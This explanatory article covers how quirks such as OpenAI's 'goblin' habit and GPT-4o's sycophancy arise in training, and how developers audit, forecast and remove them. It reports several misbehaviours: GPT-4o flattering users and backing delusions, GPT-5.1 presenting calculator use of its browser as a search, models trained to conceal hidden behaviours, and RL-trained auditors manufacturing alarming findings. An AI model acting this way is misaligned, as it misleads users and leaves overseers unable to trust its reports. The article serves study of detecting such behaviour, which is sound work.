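The loop can carry a quirk from one model to the next even if nobody rewards it again. Suppose that after reinforcement learning, 5% of Nerdy rollouts mention goblins, and that developers keep the best-scoring rollouts, 10% of which mention them. If these selected rollouts make up 2% of the next model's SFT data, they alone put goblins into 0.2% of all the examples, which is 20 times a background rate of one in 10,000. Under the growth equations, any later reward for creature words would then increase their frequency faster.

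The loop could also spread the habit beyond the Nerdy personality. If OpenAI's examples left out the Nerdy instructions, the model would have learned to mention goblins in ordinary answers, but OpenAI does not say whether the examples included those instructions. It adds that reusing such outputs in preference data could have the same effect.

A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as other tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Raccoons and pigeons have little to do with fantasy, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of comparing things to odd creatures.

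The search confirmed that creature words were in the data but didn't show how much they contributed to GPT-5.5's habit. OpenAI didn't report how many examples it found, how many of them its own models had written, or how many creatures one would expect in the dataset, which presumably includes some fantasy stories. Training a model on the same data without those examples would measure their effect.

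### Why GPT-5.5 missed the fixes

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before answering. Based on the shares given earlier, goblin mentions would fall by about two-thirds if former Nerdy users began seeing them only as often as everyone else. The drop shows how much of the total came from Nerdy conversations, but removing the personality's instructions didn't change what the model had already learned.

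OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins from its training and filtered out training data containing creature words, though the filter catches only the words on its list. Both changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause.

Creature words became more common again from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality. This is the clearest sign that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy instructions. It is weaker evidence about what caused the increase, since the two models presumably differed in many other ways.

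OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. When the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the model to draw a unicorn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI responded by adding a line to the instructions that Codex gives the model. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted the line on 28 April. It forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

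The ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*, which quotes Ars Technica. OpenAI had posted the instructions on GitHub with Codex's source code, so outsiders learned of the ban before they had an explanation for it. OpenAI later published a command for users who wanted the goblins back, which starts Codex without the lines that mention them. This works because the instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model.

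### What outsiders could find

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post written before OpenAI's explanation appeared, collects evidence and guesses from that week. It quotes Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. Arena had plotted the use of "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words by successive GPT models and said the phenomenon was real. Arena had not instructed the models to avoid mentioning creatures. Arena's separate data support OpenAI's account of the rise in these words, but not of its cause.

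The blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a few raters had been very fond of goblins and that some quirk of training had given their approval too much weight. He was right that a reward had been amplified, but OpenAI's explanation involves a reward for a personality and does not mention such raters.

The post describes about an hour of mostly failed attempts to reproduce the habit. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. It also never mentioned a goblin in ten answers about what to discuss in a conversation on fantasy and adventure. GPT-5.2, however, named "goblin" as its favourite word beginning with G and ending with N in eight of ten attempts. The post treats these results as evidence against an origin in RLHF and leans towards explaining the habit as a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out.

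These tests were poorly suited to detecting the habit. OpenAI had described creatures appearing in metaphors, and a one-word answer has no room for a metaphor. Ten answers are also a small sample. A habit found in 1% of responses would be missing from all ten about 90% of the time.

Other users got goblins without asking for them. A commenter on the post had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour and, after praising its goblins, saw them in every other turn. Gizmodo describes chat logs in which a Google employee's GPT-5.5 agent used "goblin" several times in a single day. These are anecdotes from people with a reason to report them, but the first fits OpenAI's finding that asking for playfulness makes creature words more likely.

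### Whether later models still do it

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. According to 爱范儿's *一夜之间，GPT-5.6来了，Codex没了，Claude急了* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, an OpenAI researcher said there that the company had fixed the problem and that the model would now mention goblins in moderation, where they were cute or appropriate. It makes sense to keep some mentions, because a model that could never mention goblins couldn't write a fairy tale about them.

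OpenAI does not appear to have published creature-word rates for GPT-5.6 or any later model, so the evidence for the fix is the researcher's statement. A low rate without the Codex instruction would support OpenAI's explanation of the cause. It could not show whether removing the reward or filtering the data was responsible, because OpenAI did both before training the same model.

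## How developers find quirks that nobody was looking for

A test measures only what its author thought to measure. Someone worried about flattery can write questions that invite it and count how often the model flatters, but nobody would think to test for shipwreck metaphors in baking advice before seeing one. Even SURF, which generates its own prompts, needs a description of the fault, and OpenAI counted uses of "goblin" only because a researcher had noticed the word. Developers therefore also need methods that don't require them to name the behaviour first.

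### A release that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread complaints that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

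OpenAI did not publish its reward weights, but a made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a sycophantic answer scores 0.3 points below an honest one on the main reward and 0.5 points above it on user ratings. With 80% of the weight on the main reward and 20% on user ratings, the sycophantic answer ends up 0.14 points behind, so training discourages it. Changing only the weights, to 60% and 40%, puts it 0.02 points ahead, so training encourages it.

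OpenAI's tests before release gave little warning of the model's sycophancy. The model generally did well on fixed sets of test prompts covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new model seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model said that it felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which no release test measured directly. OpenAI weighed the good results against these few impressions and released the model because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

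The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward used. A model that learns to flatter people for good ratings should do well on such a test. OpenAI's first report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the fault to an excessive focus on short-term feedback, which did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

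OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that an entire section of the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, was about avoiding sycophancy. If a fault that OpenAI already knew about could pass its release tests, one that nobody had identified could pass even more easily.

### Searching the preference data

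Developers can start looking before training, in the raters' choices. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, describe a method that finds the features raters favour without anyone proposing them first:

1. A language model converts each response into a list of numbers, and the method subtracts one response's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder then learns 32 features that describe these differences, about four of which are active in a typical pair.
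2. For each feature, a language model reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the results don't match its activity.
3. A logistic regression estimates how much each remaining feature changes a response's chance of winning, while holding length constant.

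The first two steps show how the responses in a pair differ, and so which preferences the dataset can measure. These steps need no labels, so developers can check how varied their responses are before paying raters to compare them. The third step estimates what the raters preferred.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. In votes from LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of these votes favoured an unsafe answer over a proper refusal. HH-RLHF's raters had the opposite preference, and engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points. Developers who combine the two datasets would therefore train on conflicting signals.

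In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability put a response at a 34-point disadvantage. Three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. The examples suggest that raters disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to their questions. A reward model might still learn to penalise the topic when a user asks about the environment.

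A further experiment confirmed that the refusal feature affected the reward model. A reward model trained on the LMArena votes was 8.9% accurate on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%. Reversing the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the feature was strongest raised accuracy to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other kinds of question.

The method is much less likely to find a rare quirk than a common one. The paper's example features occur in 4–45% of their datasets, and with only 32 features, one is unlikely to represent a phrase found in one response out of 500. Adding more features mostly produced redundant ones. On average, the features also captured only about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, so they don't explain everything that raters reward. The method also can't find a quirk that doesn't appear in the dataset.

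### Auditing the finished model

An automated auditor is a language model that questions another model and reports suspicious behaviour. Researchers need models with known faults to test how well auditors work. Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to investigate it. Three teams found the objective, but a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer.

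In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the exercise repeatable by using an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or becoming much peppier as a conversation continued. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

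The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, talked to a model until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a run as successful if any of the guesses was right. They compared 13 sets of tools, including these:

| Tools available to the investigator | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
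| Chat, plus a helper model that gets the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus reports from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the target's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Having a model write the user's messages can expose what it learned in training. In one case, the hidden behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, which ordinary chat rarely revealed. When the model wrote users' messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on each of two models.

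Other tools created false leads. The changes meant to increase honesty often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued those admissions. With Petri's reports, the investigator asked the target about a third as many questions of its own as it did without them, and in half of the runs where it read the reports, it used these questions to test ideas from them. It could also misread good evidence, as when the reports described a model's growing enthusiasm and it mistook this for sycophancy.

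These results probably overstate how well auditors would find a natural quirk. Half of the 6,000 example conversations demonstrated the hidden behaviour, so the models learned it strongly. Even so, the average success rate for the hardest group of models was only 22.2%. The scoring also ignores false alarms, so a run can succeed with nine wrong guesses. If the investigator found a real quirk of the original Llama model, that guess would count as wrong.

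Rare quirks are also hard to find because an auditor reads few responses. An auditor that reads 100 responses has only about a 10% chance of seeing a quirk that appears in one response out of 1,000. Its chances are better if its questions happen to bring out the quirk, as the Nerdy instructions did for goblins.

Comparing a model with an earlier version can help developers find unexpected quirks. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes a method that exaggerates the differences between a fine-tuned model's token probabilities and those of its base model. If fine-tuning made a word four times as likely, doubling the difference on a logarithmic scale makes it about 16 times as likely. A rare habit could then appear often enough for an auditor to notice.

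### Training an auditor

Auditors can improve through reinforcement learning, but they can also learn to exploit their rewards. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models, most of which had a hidden behaviour written into their system prompts. Two of their rewards failed:

- **A score for how concerning the findings looked:** The auditor learned to manufacture alarming results and to pressure models into confessing.
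- **A yes-or-no reward on targets with a hidden behaviour:** The auditor became aggressive and manipulative, and stated conclusions that it had not established.

A third reward worked better. A judge compared two investigations of the same model in the same scenario and rewarded the better one. Rosu and Wang also had to include models with no hidden behaviour to keep false alarms low, because an auditor trained only on models with hidden behaviours never learns when to report that it found nothing.

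In the best version, these harmless models made up half of the training. The small auditor scored 72.7 on audit quality and 99.6 on avoiding false positives. Opus 4.6, a larger model, scored 68.0 on audit quality. The small auditor had learned to run controlled experiments, changing the scenario or the wording and comparing the answers, instead of pressing the model to admit a quirk. Its skill carried over to AuditBench's models, whose behaviours came from fine-tuning instead of a system prompt.

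False alarms matter because most suspected quirks won't exist. Suppose an auditor checks a model for 1,000 possible quirks. The model has five of them, and the auditor detects three. If the auditor also wrongly reports 5% of the other 995, developers receive about 50 false reports along with the three true ones. If it wrongly reports only 0.4%, they receive about four false reports.

### What a clean sample proves

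Now suppose that reviewers read 3,000 responses and find no nautical phrases. If the true prevalence is $p$, the chance of a clean sample of $n$ responses is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the prevalence at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 responses, the bound is one in 1,000, because a higher prevalence would have produced at least one nautical phrase more than 95% of the time. The true figure may be far lower, or zero, but the sample can't rule out one in 1,000, which would mean a million cases in a billion responses.

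| Clean responses | 95% upper bound | Cases this allows in a billion responses |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |

This is why *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* predicts that events developers never observed will become prominent once a model is widely used.

The formula assumes that the prompts resemble those of real users, that the responses are independent, and that reviewers recognise every case. If reviewers notice only half of the nautical phrases, the bound doubles to one in 500. A reviewer who isn't looking for a quirk could easily miss more than half of the cases, so a clean sample is weak evidence that quirks nobody has named are rare.

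Kim, Gu and colleagues note in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that tight bounds on very rare failures require prohibitively large samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reduces the number of samples needed by drawing them from altered models that misbehave more often. If the altered model is 100 times as likely to write a given harmful answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as a hundredth of a case. The paper estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and its method needed 10–20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. But researchers must know which behaviour to measure before they can build a model that shows it more often.

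### Forecasting from a small test

Developers can learn about a behaviour from a test even if no response shows it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model will respond to it with a particular behaviour. This probability might be one in a million for one prompt and one in a thousand for another, although a single response to each would probably look normal.

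The riskiest prompts matter most, and a larger set of prompts will usually contain riskier ones. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that this threshold often follows a simple pattern for large $n$:

$$-\ln Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k}$$

They estimate $C$ and $k$ from the ten highest probabilities in the test, then extend the curve to larger numbers of prompts. For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and that one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. The value of $-\ln Q$ has then fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, or by a quarter. If it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase, the forecasts are:

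| Number of prompts | $-\ln Q$ | Probability for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 1 in 50 |

The last two rows go beyond the 1,000 prompts in the test.

The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they give developers false confidence.

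*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains that the forecasting method normally tends to overestimate risk, but can underestimate it if the test happens to contain no examples of a rare, high-risk kind of prompt. Suppose a model uses nautical phrases only in answers about sourdough, and one prompt in 5,000 is about sourdough. A test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of including no sourdough questions, in which case the forecast would be based entirely on prompts that don't produce the quirk. In real use, 100,000 prompts would include about 20 sourdough questions.

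Schwarzer and Niekum also trained models to make their failures easier to forecast. The simplest version often did this by making many risks worse, so they blocked any update that would increase a task's risk. In two small experiments, the corrected method made forecasts more accurate without harming performance on the main task.

Researchers can't discover an unknown quirk by forecasting, because they must specify a behaviour before they can calculate its probability. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as later prompts. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test.

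### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make their tests more realistic by using past conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has an unreleased model write a new one. An automated auditor searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and other models estimate how often known kinds occur.

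Realistic conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise a test and change its behaviour. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of traditional evaluations.

OpenAI studied about 1.3 million conversations across four releases and concluded that this method would have caught a new fault in GPT-5.1 before release. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. This was the only new type of misalignment OpenAI found in the ChatGPT conversations it studied, but its automated auditor could have missed others.

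GPT-5.1 was also the release in which "goblin" became much more common. OpenAI searched only for misaligned behaviour, and a stray "goblin" probably doesn't qualify. The replayed conversations contain both the old and the new model's replies to the same messages, so simply comparing word counts might have revealed the increase.

For known behaviours, the estimates were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rate after release, though some errors were much larger. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the method predicted 1.7 cases of the calculator fault per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real tools.

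Overall, the simulation did about as well as assuming that nothing would change from the previous release, with the smaller error for 11 of 20 behaviours. It was more useful for behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, which are the ones developers most need a warning about. For these, it had the smaller error in 8 of 11 cases.

Sample size limits how rare a behavior the method can measure. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, but a behavior at that rate would still appear 5,000 times in a billion messages. Past conversations may also not include new uses that people find for a more capable model.

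### What users notice

Users see far more responses than any test can include. A quirk that appears in one in a million responses would appear 1,000 times in a billion. But about 1,000 different people would probably each see it once, and they would have little reason to think it was part of a pattern. Users are therefore best at finding quirks that are common enough for one person to see repeatedly, or strange or harmful enough for a single case to stand out.

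The GPT-4o episode shows why complaints can reveal problems that ratings miss. Ratings are averaged over many responses, so many people who enjoy praise can outweigh a few who find it disturbing. A user who complains can describe the problem even if most users are satisfied. Within two days of finishing the update's rollout, OpenAI had seen enough early usage and feedback to know that something was wrong.

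Many users never complain, but their later messages may show that something went wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI judges to find conversations where the user's mood gets worse and to determine whether the model was responsible. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec.

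One judge found a conversation in which the model ended eight replies in a row with the same offer of further help, until the user asked it to stop. Each offer was harmless on its own. In another conversation, the user wanted to delete some spreadsheet data but did not make clear how much. The model supplied a macro that deleted whole rows, and the mistake became apparent only when the user reported losing everything.

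This approach would miss quirks that people enjoy or don't notice. A user who receives constant praise, for example, may stay cheerful throughout the conversation. The judges can also misread a user's mood. In one case, a user was drafting a desperate-sounding message for someone else, and a judge flagged a possible scam because it took the tone as a sign of the user's distress.

User reports are also poor evidence of how common a quirk is, since people are more likely to post a strange answer than an ordinary one. But once developers know from a report what to look for, they can count how often it appears across all their traffic, as OpenAI did with "goblin". The main drawback of user reports is that they come only after users have encountered the quirk. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

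## How developers prevent and remove quirks

A developer who has found a quirk can suppress it with an instruction, as OpenAI did for creature words in Codex, but the quirk stays in the model. To remove it, developers have to change the preference comparisons, the reward model, the training examples or the behaviour that training rewards. Some of these changes work only on known quirks, while others might prevent quirks that nobody has noticed.

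### Fresh comparisons for a changing policy

Suppose training raises the prevalence of nautical phrases from 0.1% to 5%. About 20 of 10,000 comparisons collected at the start are informative about the phrases, compared with about 950 of 10,000 comparisons between the new policy's responses. Those 950 are enough to detect even a 55:45 preference. On-policy collection therefore gives raters more chances to correct a quirk as it spreads, but it adds little information about a quirk that stays at 0.1%.

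Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse the same effect for a whole policy trained with DPO. If the first batch of comparisons is large enough, the update moves the policy closer to the best one. Its next responses then cover the best policy's responses better, so the next batch is more informative. Leaving out constants and some slowly growing factors, the numbers of comparisons needed are

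$$n_{\text{fixed}}\gtrsim\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{fresh}}\approx\max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\,C\right)\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error in the policy's parameters, and $R$ limits how far the best parameters can lie from the starting ones. $C$ is a version of the coverage coefficient that compares how much features vary, rather than the probabilities of single responses. With $C=1{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, a fixed dataset would need about 100,000 comparisons in the worst case, while fresh data would need about 10,000, in four rounds of 2,500.

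Fresh sampling reduces the number of comparisons needed only after the first round. Both approaches need an initial batch of about $C$ comparisons, because all the responses in that batch come from the starting model. If that model almost never shows the relevant behaviour, $C$ is very large even with fresh sampling.

Kim and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on general chat. They measured its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length:

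| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.0% |
| Fixed comparisons, three passes | 41.3% |
| Fresh comparisons, one round | 39.8% |
| Fresh comparisons, two rounds | 43.2% |
| Fresh comparisons, three rounds | 45.4% |

A reward model, rather than people, chose the winners in these comparisons. This costs less than human labeling, but a reward model that mistakenly gives a bonus to nautical phrases would do so in every round. Kim and colleagues note that the policy ends up with the preferences of the person or model that supplies the labels.

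Repeated rounds can also make a small mistake much worse. In one existing method, REBEL, each round penalises distance from the previous round's policy instead of the original model, so the same reward can shift the policy by the full amount again every round. In the earlier example, a bonus of 0.2 and a KL weight of 0.05 multiply the odds of a nautical phrase by 55. Starting from 0.1%, full optimisation would bring the phrase to 5.2% of responses after one round, 75% after two and 99% after three.

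In the chat experiment, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. Kim and colleagues corrected the method by subtracting part of the reward that the policy had already absorbed. With this correction, the win rate reached 44.1% in the fifth round and was still rising. Keeping the penalty tied to the original model also prevents the compounding.

Another proposed method depends less on the starting model. Half of the comparisons in each round come from the current policy, and half from a fixed distribution chosen so that responses vary in every direction of a known set of features. In theory, two rounds are enough, whatever the starting model's coverage. This could show raters rare features, but only if the chosen features can represent the quirk.

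### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

Many additional comparisons only confirm what a reward model already scores correctly. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, instead use the reward model to find responses that it scores wrongly. Their method, REFORM, works as follows:

1. Developers prepare one policy that follows the recorded preferences and another that follows the reversed preferences, so that it tends to write poor answers.
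2. To find a poor answer with a high score, REFORM writes one with the second policy. At each step it considers only the most likely next tokens and picks the one that most raises the reward, with an adjustment to keep the text fluent.
3. To find a good answer with a low score, it does the opposite with the first policy.
4. It keeps a new answer only if the reward model ranks it on the wrong side of the original answer it should beat or lose to.
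5. Developers add the corrected pairs to the data and train a new reward model.

The search tends to find features that might mislead the reward model, so developers don't have to guess them. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives nautical phrases a bonus of 0.85, and the second policy is writing an answer that blames the wrong cause for flat bread. If "run aground" is among the likely continuations, the search will tend to choose it because it raises the score. The corrected pair then ranks a plain answer with the right cause above a nautical answer with the wrong one, which separates the two features.

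Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM with a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF and on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. They searched for variants of only the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already fitted best, because earlier research had found that such pairs have the most influence. They then altered the test responses in four ways, such as adding padding or misspelling harmful words. On average, the repaired reward models lost less accuracy under these changes than the originals, although the repair did not help with capitalised words. Accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH-RLHF and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails.

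REFORM uses its two policies to determine which answers are good. If the policy that follows the preferences has the quirk itself, REFORM will treat that policy's quirky answers as good, and may even add pairs that favour them. The search also can't reach a phrase that is never among the most likely next tokens, which excludes many rare quirks in most contexts. Pathmanathan and Huang add that REFORM finds failures without explaining them, and that nobody could generate every possible failure. They used the generated pairs directly to save money, but suggest that people could label them first, which would be a good use of raters' time when the target is quirks.

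### Adding ties to cancel a known feature

Once developers know that a feature distorts the reward, they can add comparisons that teach the model to ignore it. *Selective Tie Learning* uses ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the unwanted feature. It labels the response with the feature as the winner half of the time.

In the two-feature example, nautical answers won seven of ten comparisons by luck, which gave the phrase a weight of $\ln(7/3)=0.85$. Suppose developers add 100 ties, each between a plain answer and the same answer with a nautical phrase, and mark the nautical answer as the winner in 50 of them. Nautical answers have now won 57 of 110 comparisons, so the weight falls to $\ln(57/53)=0.07$. Both answers in each tie give the same cause for the problem, so the ties don't affect the weight for a correct diagnosis.

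Ties are not equally useful. If $m$ is the score gap that the model currently gives the two versions, then for each unit of difference in the feature, the correction from one tie is proportional to

$$\tfrac12\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)$$

A gap of 0.85 gives a correction of 0.20, a gap of 0.1 gives 0.025, and a gap of zero gives no correction. The paper's simplest method therefore trains a model on the original comparisons, measures its gap on every candidate tie, and keeps the ties with the largest gaps.

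The researchers tested this with DPO on a Llama model of about 1 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to prefer the better of two hotels, judged mainly on price, distance and star rating. Seven irrelevant details, such as the size of the lobby, usually looked better for the better hotel. In another, it had to prefer a safe response to an unsafe one, and the safe response usually contained more blue-diamond emojis. The table gives accuracy on test pairs in which the researchers had reversed these links:

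| Ties added to 5,000 comparisons | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| 500 chosen at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 with the largest gaps | 92.1% | 68.4% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 75.5% |

Without any ties, the model's accuracy on the reversed hotel pairs was only 30.5%, well below chance. The improvement on emojis came with a drop in accuracy where the original link still held, from 96.1% to 92.6% with all 2,000 ties. Some loss is expected when a model stops using a clue that did predict the labels.

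In another experiment, the researchers tried to repair the model that had already learned the emoji link by training it further on comparisons and ties. Its accuracy improved, but its reliance on emojis didn't fall. Adding or removing emojis typically changed its implied reward by about 4.5 points before the repair and 5.0 afterwards. The typical change was only 0.8 points for a model trained on the same data from the original starting point. A repaired model can therefore score better on a test and still rely on emojis, although this result comes from small models and one training recipe.

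To make ties, developers need to know the feature and have a reliable way to change it without changing the quality of the answer. This is easier with creature words than with a vague habit such as overfamiliarity. The paper leaves open what to do when the feature is unknown. It mentions an earlier method that doesn't require knowing the feature. That method takes two responses written for other prompts and labels them a tie for the current one. Those responses usually differ in substance too, so the paper's theory doesn't cover them.

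### Separating real and accidental features automatically

CausalRM, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, attempts to remove accidental features without a list of them. It splits the list of numbers that represents a response into two parts and uses only one of them for the score. It adds three kinds of training pressure to the usual loss:

- **Compression:** A penalty limits how much information each part carries, so that features which contribute little to predicting preferences tend to drop out of the scored part.
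- **Reconstruction:** Together, the two parts must still reproduce the original representation, which gives the model a reason to store discarded details such as length in the unscored part.
- **An opponent:** A second predictor tries to work out raters' choices from the unscored part. Training changes the representation to make this harder, which moves anything that predicts preferences out of that part.

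To test it, the researchers planted a spurious feature in HH-RLHF by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. They then trained several reward models on the altered data. In the test set, they added the phrase to preferred and rejected responses equally often.

| Reward model | Accuracy with ordinary data | Accuracy with the planted phrase |
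|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| InfoRM (compression without the split) | 70.8% | 66.8% |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% |

CausalRM lost only 1.7 percentage points, compared with 11.4 for the standard model. InfoRM lost 4.0 points, which suggests that compression accounts for much of the benefit. But a reward model that resists one planted phrase does not necessarily produce a good policy. In separate experiments on mathematics, the SFT model started with 66.9% accuracy on problems like those in training. Reinforcement learning with InfoRM reduced this to 48.0%, while the standard reward model raised it to 67.8% and CausalRM raised it to 74.0%.

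It isn't obvious why CausalRM ignores the planted phrase so well. The phrase predicts raters' choices in the training data, so the opponent should push it into the scored part along with the features raters care about. It probably helps that better clues were available and that compression favours a small number of them. The phrase was also common, so the result doesn't show what would happen to a rare quirk.

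### Cleaning the training examples

A good reward model doesn't help if the quirk comes from SFT examples. The simplest remedy is to search the examples for the quirk and remove those that contain it, as OpenAI did with creature words. If the model applies a behaviour in too many situations, developers can add examples that show when not to use it, as in the Tülu 3 experiments.

A filter can be worthwhile even if it misses some cases. Suppose the SFT examples would lead the model to show a rewarded quirk in 2% of its responses, and a filter reduces that to 0.2%. Under the Beam equation, the quirk would then take about 511/c batches to reach half of all responses, instead of 57/c. If training ends between those two points, the filter will have kept the quirk from becoming that common.

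Filters screen text by its content, but a model can also pick up a trait from text that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues described this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In the set-up outlined in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers use a prompt to tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue number sequences such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tune a student model on the sequences alone. The student sometimes becomes fond of cats too, and can answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

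Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that traits also passed through code and written reasoning. It lists several proposed explanations, including hidden links between tokens, but researchers have not settled on one.

Ordinary prose can carry a trait as well. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrased other text, and the researchers trained a student model on only the faithful paraphrases. When the teacher favoured dolphins, paraphrases of unrelated text raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points, and paraphrases of text that contradicted the teacher's preference raised it by 18.1 points. Content filtering is evidently not enough in such cases, and the paper suggests recording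 which model wrote each example and testing that model for unwanted traits.

If a model overuses the word "goblin" and developers filter the word out of its answers, the remaining text might therefore still pass some of the habit to a student model trained on it. However, the clear evidence comes from teachers and students built on the same model, and results across different models are mixed. The experiments also used strong preferences that researchers had deliberately given the teacher. A tic found in 1% of responses may have a much weaker effect on the student.

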